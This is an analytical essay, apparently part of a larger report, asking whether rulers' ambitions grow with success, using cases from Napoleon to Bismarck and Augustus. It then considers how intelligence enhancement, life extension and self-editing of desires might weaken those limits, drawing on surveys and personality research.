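In November 1813, after Napoleon's crushing defeat at Leipzig, the allied powers meeting at Frankfurt offered to let him remain emperor of a France that still reached the Rhine. He delayed, though people often say that he refused, and on 1 December his foreign minister, Caulaincourt, accepted the terms in a letter that Weapons and Warfare quotes. By then the allies were hardening their position, and soon insisted on the French borders of 1791. Even a quick answer might not have brought peace, because the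 British government rejected terms that its own envoy had approved.

Napoleon had missed an earlier chance for peace that summer. According to Weapons and Warfare, he did not answer Austria's four minimum conditions until the day after the armistice expired, and then he accepted only some of them. It is less clear what he turned down in June, when he spent eight hours with the Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich. Price (2012), in *Napoleon and Metternich in 1813*, finds that the three published accounts contradict one another. Price uses two neglected accounts, including Napoleon's own, given a few hours later, to clarify whether Metternich offered any concrete terms.

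Price (2014), in *Napoleon*, a book on the last two years of the empire, asks why Napoleon gambled on total victory when compromise would have let him keep his throne. According to Schneid's review, Price's answer is that Napoleon believed only military victory could save his rule, although reports from his own prefects and police suggested that the French would have rallied to him if he had made peace. Schneid finds this persuasive but wants more research in the prefects' archives, and notes that Napoleon's willingness to discuss peace in the summer of 1813 seems to count against this argument.

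If Price is right, even a ruler who wanted only to keep his throne might have fought on. Suppose Napoleon thought he had a 30% chance of surviving as emperor after a humiliating peace and a 50% chance if he kept fighting. He would fight, however little he cared about Germany or Italy. If his real chance after a peace was 80%, he misjudged the odds disastrously, but we can't infer from that whether his ambition had a limit.

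Other historians think Napoleon cared about more than survival. Selin quotes Felix Markham, who says that Napoleon was not ready to lose the prestige of his wider empire, and that he expected peace to end his unchecked rule within France. The frontiers that had looked like a triumph in 1802 had become a humiliation, because he had held far more since then. Success had raised the amount he needed to feel successful, at least until further defeats lowered it.

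Historians who study Napoleon's whole career tend to doubt that he had a master plan. Selin cites Geoffrey Ellis, who thinks Napoleon's ambition grew through opportunism, and Philip Dwyer, who argues that each campaign created new enemies, so the wars could end only with his defeat. According to a City Journal review, Esdaile treats Napoleon's aggression and lust for power as the main cause of the wars, while giving some weight to international politics. Adam Zamoyski thinks Napoleon was no more ambitious than Wellington, Nelson or Alexander, but that circumstances gave him far more scope. Zamoyski's view is the most worrying for anyone who relies on human ambition to limit itself, because if he is right, many ordinarily ambitious people would do the same with the same opportunities.

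### Alexander and Caesar

The evidence about Alexander the Great dates from too long after his death to show much about how his aims changed. He died in 323 BC, and Arrian, the ancient historian modern historians usually trust most, wrote more than four centuries later. Arrian relied mainly on accounts by two men who had served with Alexander. One of them, Ptolemy, had become king of Egypt and had good reason to make the conquests look glorious.

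Alexander invaded the Persian empire in 334 BC, officially to punish Persia for its earlier attack on Greece. According to Arrian, the Persian king Darius later offered him everything west of the Euphrates, and Alexander refused, although his general Parmenion favored accepting. He went on as far as India, where his soldiers refused to go further. If he began with only the official aim, his ambition grew enormously. But Diodorus, who wrote nearly three centuries after the invasion, says that Alexander threw a spear into the shore on arrival and claimed Asia as his prize. By that account, he wanted most of the territory he conquered from the start.

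Arrian admits that he doesn't know what Alexander was planning when he died, but he thinks Alexander would never have stopped, and would have competed with himself if he had run out of rivals. Many later writers have repeated this judgement, but it is a guess about a man Arrian never met.

Historians know much more about Julius Caesar, because his own books and some of his contemporaries' letters survive. Before the civil war that began in 49 BC, he offered to give up most of his army and provinces if he could stand for consul without first returning to Rome as a private citizen. His opponents refused. By 44 BC he was dictator for life and preparing to invade the Parthian empire, in what is now Iraq and Iran.

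Caesar's stated aims clearly grew, but he may also have been afraid of prosecution. After his decisive victory he reportedly said that his enemies would have convicted him in court if he had not turned to his army. Historians disagree about how real that danger was. According to one story, he wept in Spain as a fairly junior official because Alexander had conquered so much by the same age. If the story is true, he had large ambitions long before he had an army. But Suetonius and Plutarch, who both tell it, wrote about 150 years after his death and place it at different points in his career.

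### Hitler

Judged by his public statements, Adolf Hitler's aims grew fast. In a speech on 26 September 1938, he called the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial demand in Europe. He occupied Prague less than six months later and invaded Poland in September 1939.

Hugh Trevor-Roper and many other historians think that Hitler was lying about aims he already had. Their best evidence is *Mein Kampf*, in which he demanded land in eastern Europe at Russia's expense. He wrote it in the 1920s, before he held power. Historians who believe in a fixed programme disagree about its final goal. Some think he wanted to dominate Europe, while others think he hoped eventually to challenge the United States for world power.

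In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), A. J. P. Taylor rejected the idea that Hitler followed a programme. He portrayed Hitler as an opportunist with fairly traditional German aims who exploited other governments' mistakes. Taylor dismissed the grand schemes in *Mein Kampf* as daydreams.

On the first reading, Hitler's successes revealed his aims but did little to enlarge them. Those aims might have been satiable, since his programme had a last step and he could in principle have finished it. But he would have reached that step only after conquering the Soviet Union and causing the deaths of millions of people, so the limit would have protected almost nobody. Concessions such as the Sudetenland could not satisfy him, because he wanted them partly as steps towards something much larger.

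On Taylor's reading, Hitler had no fixed stopping point, and how much he took depended on how much resistance he expected. If so, firm opposition might have held him back for years without satisfying him, and he could have started again whenever his neighbours looked weak.

Many historians now combine the two views and think that Hitler held to a few very large aims for most of his career but improvised the timing and methods. If so, he is a poor example of escalating ambition, because his 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union carried out an idea he had published about fifteen years earlier.

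### Bismarck and Augustus

Otto von Bismarck, as Prussia's chief minister, won three wars between 1864 and 1871 and united Germany. Country Studies says he then sincerely regarded the new empire as "satiated" and tried to convince other states that it wanted peace. He sought no more territory in Europe for the rest of his time in office.

Bismarck kept to this policy under heavy pressure. Hildebrand (1995), in *Reich*, quotes Bismarck's aide Friedrich von Holstein, who wrote in 1888 that almost everyone around him except the chancellor favoured war. Russell later chose Holstein as an example of a man who loved power for its own sake. Hildebrand adds that Bismarck's restraint made Germany less powerful relative to other states, which were acquiring territory.

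The policy had exceptions. *The War Scare of 1875* describes a speech of November 1871 in which Bismarck argued that attack was often the best defence, so he had not ruled out another war. He also changed course on colonies. According to Henry Kissinger's account, quoted on the school page *Dropping the pilot*, Bismarck told an advocate of colonies that his map of Africa consisted of Russia, France and Germany in between. Domestic politics later forced him to change his position, and Germany acquired several African colonies in the 1880s.

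Fear may also explain much of Bismarck's restraint. The introduction to his memoirs in German History in Documents and Images mentions his "nightmare of coalitions", in which other powers would combine against Germany. His case shows that a successful conqueror can stop, but it doesn't prove that he wanted no more land.

He showed much less restraint about office. He had been a chief minister since 1862, and he left in 1890, two weeks before he turned 75, only because the young Emperor William II forced him out. The popular historian Guttman writes that Bismarck had found life after unification a dull anticlimax. He may have stayed because he enjoyed power, or because he trusted nobody else to manage his complicated alliances. In the second case, he was using office to protect what he had won, a task he could never finish.

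Bismarck's successors gave him some reason for distrust. Hildebrand describes how they gave up his treaty with Russia and later built a fleet that threatened Britain. In 1911 the industrialist Hugo Stinnes predicted that a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe, but Germany went to war in 1914. Neighbouring countries had been safer while Bismarck clung to his job. A ruler's limited appetite for territory protects other people only while he is in charge, so giving up power voluntarily can make the world more dangerous.

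The emperor Augustus died in AD 14, after dominating Rome for more than forty years. Tacitus, writing about a century later, says that Augustus left a document in his own handwriting advising his successors to keep the empire within its borders. Some historians suspect that his successor, Tiberius, invented or adjusted this advice, because it suited Tiberius's cautious policy.

Even if Augustus's advice to stop conquering was genuine, he reached this view late. He had annexed Egypt, conquered northern Spain and the Alps, and boasted in his own account of his reign that he had extended Rome's frontiers. In AD 9, German tribes destroyed three of his legions. He seems more likely to have lowered his aims because of that defeat than because success had satisfied him. Tacitus wondered whether Augustus gave the advice out of fear or jealousy. A jealous emperor might tell his heirs to stop conquering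 so that none of them could outdo him, which would show a wish for status rather than contentment.

Augustus never gave up power over Rome itself. In 27 BC he announced that he was returning control of the state to the senate and people, but then accepted command of provinces that contained most of the army. Suetonius says that he twice considered restoring the republic and decided it would be dangerous for both himself and the state. He ruled until he died at 75. He and Bismarck both stopped seeking land in Europe but held on to office, so a ruler who is content with his borders may still not intend to retire.

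### Why famous conquerors can't give a rate

People study Napoleon and Alexander because they conquered so much. A list of great conquerors would therefore include rulers whose aims grew with success even if such rulers were extremely rare. It would leave out a duke who won one valley and spent the rest of his life improving it, because hardly anyone writes about him.

It would also leave out ambitious rulers who failed early. Suppose 100 kings all raise their aims after every victory, and each has an even chance of winning each war. After five wars, only about three will have won every time. Historians will remember those three as conquerors of boundless ambition, while the other 97 may look unlucky or even modest. Famous cases could therefore make escalation look more common than it is, or they could leave out most examples of it.

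To estimate how often rulers' aims grow with success, researchers would have to start with every ruler who won a war and compare what each wanted before and after. This is much harder than counting attempts to evade term limits, because a president has to do something visible to stay in office, while most rulers left no candid record of their aims. Napoleon's letters and remarks from 1795 to 1797 are enough to show that a person's plans can grow with success, so human ambition does not always limit itself. But they can't show whether one in three successful rulers is like him or one in a hundred.

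## Whether the limits would survive enhancement

The argument's fifth premise claims that the limits on ambition would survive enhancement. No real case can test this, because every ruler so far has had an ordinary human brain and lifespan. Greater intelligence, a longer life and control over one's own mind could come separately, and each would affect different limits. For example, a ruler who lived for 300 years with an ordinary mind would escape the limit that death sets, but he might still want his subjects to admire him.

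Nothing available in 2026 comes close to enhancement in this sense. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on raising human intelligence and wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2*, is thinking of gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. He notes that companies already screen embryos to lower future children's risk of disease, and he thinks related methods are the most likely route to much higher intelligence. A commenter on the essay guessed that gains of even 20 to 30 points were about 50 years away. A reply suggested that $200 million to $1 billion might produce the technology within 5 or 10 years, not counting the time the children would need to grow up.

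People who want a much longer life can't buy one yet. Bryan Johnson spends $2 million a year trying to be 18 again, according to The Independent, but the longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122. The nearest thing to editing a desire is probably a weight-loss drug such as semaglutide, which makes people less hungry, but no drug reduces a politician's desire for higher office.

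### How long people want to live

Death would still limit most people's ambitions after a cure for ageing if most people declined the cure or stopped taking it, and some evidence suggests they would. In *How much is enough in a perfect world*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked 2,392 people, and then another 6,239, what level of seven good things they would choose if they could have any level. Medical Xpress' *Around the world, people have surprisingly modest notions of the 'ideal' life* (2018) reports that they typically wanted to live to about 90. When they imagined a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, two years less than Calment's actual lifespan. The median ideal IQ was about 130, 30 points above average.

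The researchers also asked about happiness, pleasure, health, self-esteem and individual freedom, on a scale from 0 to 100. People typically wanted 70 to 80. Since individual freedom is close to what this report calls autonomy, the result suggests that many people want only a limited amount of it. But the researchers didn't ask how much power people would like over others.

People in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan wanted less for themselves than people elsewhere did, but they did not want less for society on measures such as technological advancement and national security. A ruler from a culture that values moderation might therefore live simply and still have large plans for his country.

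Other researchers found a much stronger wish for long life when they promised good health in mind and body. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, asked 1,000 Americans whether they wanted to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. Most chose 85 if only their mind or only their body would stay young. If both would, 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% chose to live indefinitely.

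These results conflict less than they seem to. Only 20% of the Americans chose 85 when the researchers promised full health, and 42% chose an unlimited life, so the median American chose either 120 or 150, which is close to the median Hornsey and colleagues found. But the median is a poor guide to who would hold power in the long run. If most people died at 120 and two-fifths kept living, only those two-fifths could accumulate 200 years of experience, savings and political contacts.

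People may also change their minds as they approach the age they once thought ideal. In *To Live or Die*, Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues (2021) studied 121 Portuguese people aged 100 or more. About 31% wanted to live longer, 31% did not, and 38% took no clear position, often because they left the matter to God. Among those who wanted to live longer, one hoped to see a grandson graduate and another wanted to reach at least 103. Those who did not want to live longer complained of long nights, uselessness, loneliness and pain. People were more likely to want more time if they felt healthy and had somebody to confide in.

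A pill for eternal youth would remove many of those complaints. A woman who says at 40 that she wants to live to 120 may feel differently at 119, if she is fit and her great-granddaughter is about to graduate. If she always wants ten more years, she would never choose to die, even though each extension is modest. *How Long Would You Like to Live* reports that people who want long lives tend to have a stronger sense of purpose, which rulers with a mission presumably have too.

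Some philosophers think an endless life would become boring. *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism* replies that boredom would become a serious problem only after many thousands of years, if at all. If that is right, boredom would not make a ruler lose interest in power soon enough to help his subjects.

On 3 September 2025, a live broadcast picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both then 72, discussing much longer lives as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. The Associated Press account in Newsday (2025) relies largely on their interpreters, because the microphones caught few of the leaders' own words. Xi's interpreter said that people once rarely reached 70, but that now "you are still a child at 70". Putin's interpreter said that, with continued organ transplants, people would grow younger and perhaps even become immortal. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality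 in hot-mic moment* (2025) attributes a later remark about living to 150 to Xi, but the Associated Press could not tell who made it. Putin later confirmed the conversation and said Xi had raised the subject.

Semafor points out that ageing affects the whole body, so replacing organs one by one probably won't prevent it. Their small talk on the red carpet also doesn't show that either man plans to rule at 150. Still, the interviewer in *João Pedro de Magalhães on the Ethics of Longevity* cites the conversation when he asks about the danger of "eternal dictators".

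A cure for ageing would most prolong the rule of dictators who are hardest to remove. If a dictator gains power at 50, would die at 80 without the cure, and has a 5% chance each year of losing power, he will rule for about 16 years on average. The cure would raise this only to 20. If his yearly risk is 1%, the cure would raise the average from 26 years to 100.

A long life might also make a ruler more careful. A man of 75 who starts a dangerous war risks perhaps ten years of life. If he expected to live for another 500, he would have far more to lose and might fight fewer rash wars. He would also have more reason to begin projects that take a century, as Bostrom and colleagues expect of patient people, and he might be much harder to outlast.

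### Safer gambles and new wants

Enhancement could change what a ruler does without changing his desires. The ruler described earlier values *w* provinces at *w*/(*w* + 1) and can gamble them all on a war with a neighbour of equal size. The table shows what happens if he starts with four provinces, wins every war and always finds another neighbour of equal size.

| Chance of ruin in each war | Most provinces he can hold and still attack | Provinces when he stops |
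|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 8 |
| 1% | 49 | 64 |
| 0.1% | 499 | 512 |

His desires are the same in every row, and he stops later only because the wars are safer. By contrast, a ruler who wanted ten provinces and had no use for more would stop at 16 in every row, because his second victory would take him past ten. An increase in ability therefore weakens the limit set by a satiable desire much less than the limit set by diminishing returns.

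Greater intelligence won't make wars safer for rulers if their neighbours become equally intelligent. But it might prevent some wars by helping rulers see where they would lead. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that cleverer people find it easier to work out consequences, such as how fast an epidemic will grow from its first thousand cases. Greater intelligence might have kept Napoleon from invading Russia, but it might also have helped him find a better way to invade England.

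New abilities also give people new things to want. Someone with 500 years to live might want a forest that takes 200 years to mature. In the report's first table, a person with one bounded want stopped at about 4.6 units of power when each unit required 0.01 of effort. If enhancement gave her ten separate wants of that kind, she would stop at about 46. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about complicated goals applies here too, because each new want might be impossible to satisfy fully.

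However, many new wants would require little power. Someone who learned to enjoy advanced mathematics would mostly need paper and free time, and might find the work of governing harder to tolerate. Whether new abilities make a person more dangerous depends on whether she now wants things that belong to other people.

### Respect from less able people

Esteem restrains a ruler only if he values the opinion of people who admire restraint, and a much more intelligent ruler might not. There is no direct evidence, because nobody that much more intelligent exists, but ordinary differences in ability provide some indirect evidence. Surgeons enjoy their patients' gratitude even though most patients can't judge the quality of the surgery. Parents want their small children to love them but don't let them choose their own bedtime.

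These examples suggest that a person can value affection from people whose judgement she ignores. An enhanced ruler might love cheering crowds and still think they were too slow to understand why he had to stay in office. Benson-Tilsen lists this among the dangers of raising intelligence: very clever people could become enamoured of their own abilities, trust themselves too much about when to break rules, and stop listening to advice.

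However, people often need very little intelligence to recognise an abuse of power. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's skill still knows whether she agreed to the operation. So a ruler who wanted respect for his character rather than his brilliance would have some reason to care what ordinary people thought.

Other enhanced people could replace the lost audience, but they might admire brilliant discoveries more than retiring on time. A small group of equals might also compete fiercely for rank, since Anderson and Hildreth found that people care how their status compares with others'.

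### Changing one's own desires

People who could edit their own minds might solve the problem of ambition by reducing it directly. A minister whose ambition was ruining her marriage could do this, much as a dieter takes a drug to reduce hunger. But she could also keep the ambition and remove a scruple that restrained it, such as a reluctance to jail her opponents.

Her existing desires would influence the choice. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that most agents have reason to protect their final goals from change, because a future self with different goals wouldn't pursue the present ones. Humans protect their goals less consistently. Smokers often wish they didn't want to smoke, and some ambitious people may feel the same way about power. Plutarch's Pyrrhus might have taken a drug that made him content with Epirus, but Caesar, who mocked Sulla for resigning, probably would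 not have.

Even if people were as likely to reduce their ambition as to remove their scruples, competition for office would favour those who removed their scruples. In a group of 1,000 equally able politicians, 100 might reduce their ambition and leave politics, while another 100 remove a scruple and each become three times as likely to win office as any of the 800 who change nothing. The 100 without the scruple would then win about 27% of the offices, despite being only 10% of the original group.

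The advantage could shift to less ambitious people if voters or allies could check what a candidate had done to her own mind. A general who could prove that he had lost any wish to rule would be a much safer choice to command the army. At present he can only make a promise, as Mandela did, which others may believe because breaking it would embarrass him. But a dictator could use the same test to find out which of his officers were ambitious.

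Someone might also lose her scruples gradually. She might first remove her nervousness about public speaking, then her guilt about exaggerating, and then her guilt about lying. Each change would leave her with slightly fewer objections to the next, so she could end up with a character she would have rejected at the start. A rule that she must wait a year and consult a friend before each change might help, as long as she still respected rules.

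Benson-Tilsen thinks it might be good to give people tools to influence their own traits, such as kindness, but warns that others might coerce them. A ruler who controlled such tools could keep his own ambition and make his subjects more obedient. They might then stop wanting the freedom he had taken, and he could no longer judge from their praise, even if it was sincere, whether he deserved it.

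### The case for greater intelligence

Benson-Tilsen mainly asks whether raising human intelligence would make a catastrophe from advanced AI more or less likely, but much of his reasoning also applies to ambitious rulers. He begins *HIA and X-risk part 1* with the reversal test, taken from Bostrom's work on human enhancement. Making people less intelligent probably wouldn't make the world safer, and it would be surprising if the present level happened to be the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. He admits that this isn't really a proof.

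He also argues that good results usually require more ideas than bad results do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon needs a great deal of knowledge to do it in a way that helps. A few hundred soldiers can carry out a coup without any new ideas, while designing a constitution that prevents coups is difficult. He also thinks greater intelligence would make society richer, leaving people with less reason to seize power and more time to care about others. If everyone had access to it, it would strengthen the majority who enforce moral rules as well as the minority who break them.

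Benson-Tilsen says that some of the objections he lists in the second essay give him real pause. One objection on the list is that society would be worse at regulating people with unusual minds, because others would find it harder to teach them good values, offer them suitable friends, understand what they were doing, notice their lies or punish them. Another is that fast changes would disrupt institutions that have adapted to people as they are. He points out that this objection answers the reversal test, because it gives a reason why the present level of intelligence might be safest.

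The first of these objections is stronger for some abuses of power than for others. It doesn't take unusual intelligence to notice that a president has stayed past the end of his term. But most presidents who stay change the law first, and a very clever one would be better at persuading millions of people to ask him to change it, as Rwandans asked Kagame.

Benson-Tilsen illustrates the objection that enhanced people might be no wiser by imagining a three-year-old with the strength of an adult. The child wouldn't do too much harm if he also had an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous. Benson-Tilsen replies in the first essay that wisdom and good judgement are difficult mental tasks, so intelligence should help with them too.

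One commenter doubts that greater intelligence helps much. Assuming his own IQ is 145, he estimates that about 11 million people are cleverer than he is, and says almost none of them are working to prevent an AI catastrophe. Other estimates in the discussion are lower. Many of the people he counts may disagree with him about the danger or have other things to do, so their inaction is weak evidence that they lack wisdom. It does suggest that intelligence alone doesn't make people agree about what matters most.

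### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Even if intelligence doesn't make people much wiser, it need not make them want more power. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) combines the results of many studies that measured both mental ability and personality. In the table, 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, and the figures are corrected for measurement error.

| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | People studied |
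|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 0.26 | 357,568 |
| Dominance | 0.11 | 418,630 |
| Ambition | 0.06 | 46,473 |
| Narcissism | 0.03 | 8,609 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.01 | 3,247 |

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, an analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relation between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people without much concern for morality). More intelligent people scored slightly lower on one part of psychopathy.

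Intelligence and dominance have a small positive correlation, which falls only to 0.10 when *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023) leaves out the largest sample. If intelligence causes the greater dominance and the pattern continues at higher levels, a gain of 30 IQ points would raise dominance by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which most people wouldn't notice in a friend. But the share of people as dominant as today's top 2.3% would rise to about 3.7%, and a gain of 50 points would raise it to about 5%. A small change in the average can therefore add many people at the extreme, and future rulers are more likely to come from that group.

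The figure for compassion offers limited reassurance, because nearly all the participants probably come from that one large sample. Compassion also has a slightly negative correlation (−0.07) with fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Machiavellianism has a correlation of 0.20 with fluid ability, though that figure comes from only 1,070 people. Raising one kind of intelligence might affect character differently from raising another.

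Dominance is also just one reason to want power. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues) separates the desire for dominance from the desire for prestige and the desire to lead. Somebody with little desire to push others around may still think she should be in charge because she would do the job best, and greater intelligence would give her more reason to think so.

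Research on gifted people gives some idea of what happens at higher intelligence. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"* finds that giftedness is reliably linked to only two of the five main personality traits. Gifted people are more open to new ideas and experiences, and they are lower in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. Less anxious people might feel safe sooner and so have less reason to seek power for protection, but they might also be less afraid to attempt a risky coup.

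These studies suggest that enhanced people would, on average, want power about as much as other people do. But they compare people who were born different, and none followed anyone whose intelligence suddenly rose. They also don't show that enhancement would be safe, because an enhanced person with an ordinary wish to dominate would be much better at satisfying it.

### Who would be enhanced first

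How ambitious the first enhanced people are will depend partly on which technology arrives first. Adults could use life extension, so current rulers and billionaires might be among the first to get it. Surveys of the general public are weak evidence of how ambitious such people are. Embryo selection can't enhance anyone already born, so a ruler could use it only to produce a cleverer heir, who would need decades to grow up and might not share his aims.

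Benson-Tilsen argues that it would be impractical and ethically fraught to give enhancement only to morally good people, so he assumes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that everyone will have access. But he expects equal access only after the expensive early stages of development. If those lasted 20 years, a privileged group could gain a long lead over everyone else in education, money and office.

People who chose enhancement early might also be unusual. Most participants in Hornsey and colleagues' research wanted only moderately high intelligence, so people who wanted far more might resemble the minority who want unlimited money. Benson-Tilsen suggests that early adopters may be more willing to break rules, and that some parents may want to enlist their enhanced children in a cause. He adds that persecution could make enhanced people selfish or antisocial.

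Many enhanced people might restrain one another, but only if they thought independently. Suppose one of them tries to seize power and each of five others has a 70% chance of resisting. The chance that none of the five resists is about 1 in 400 if they decide independently, but 30% if they all think alike. Benson-Tilsen worries that members of a close early group would express the same views and check each other's mistakes less.

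Independent rivals may restrain one another without protecting anyone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were each strong enough to stop the others from taking all of Poland, so they divided it. Enhanced rivals could make a similar bargain over people too weak to take part.
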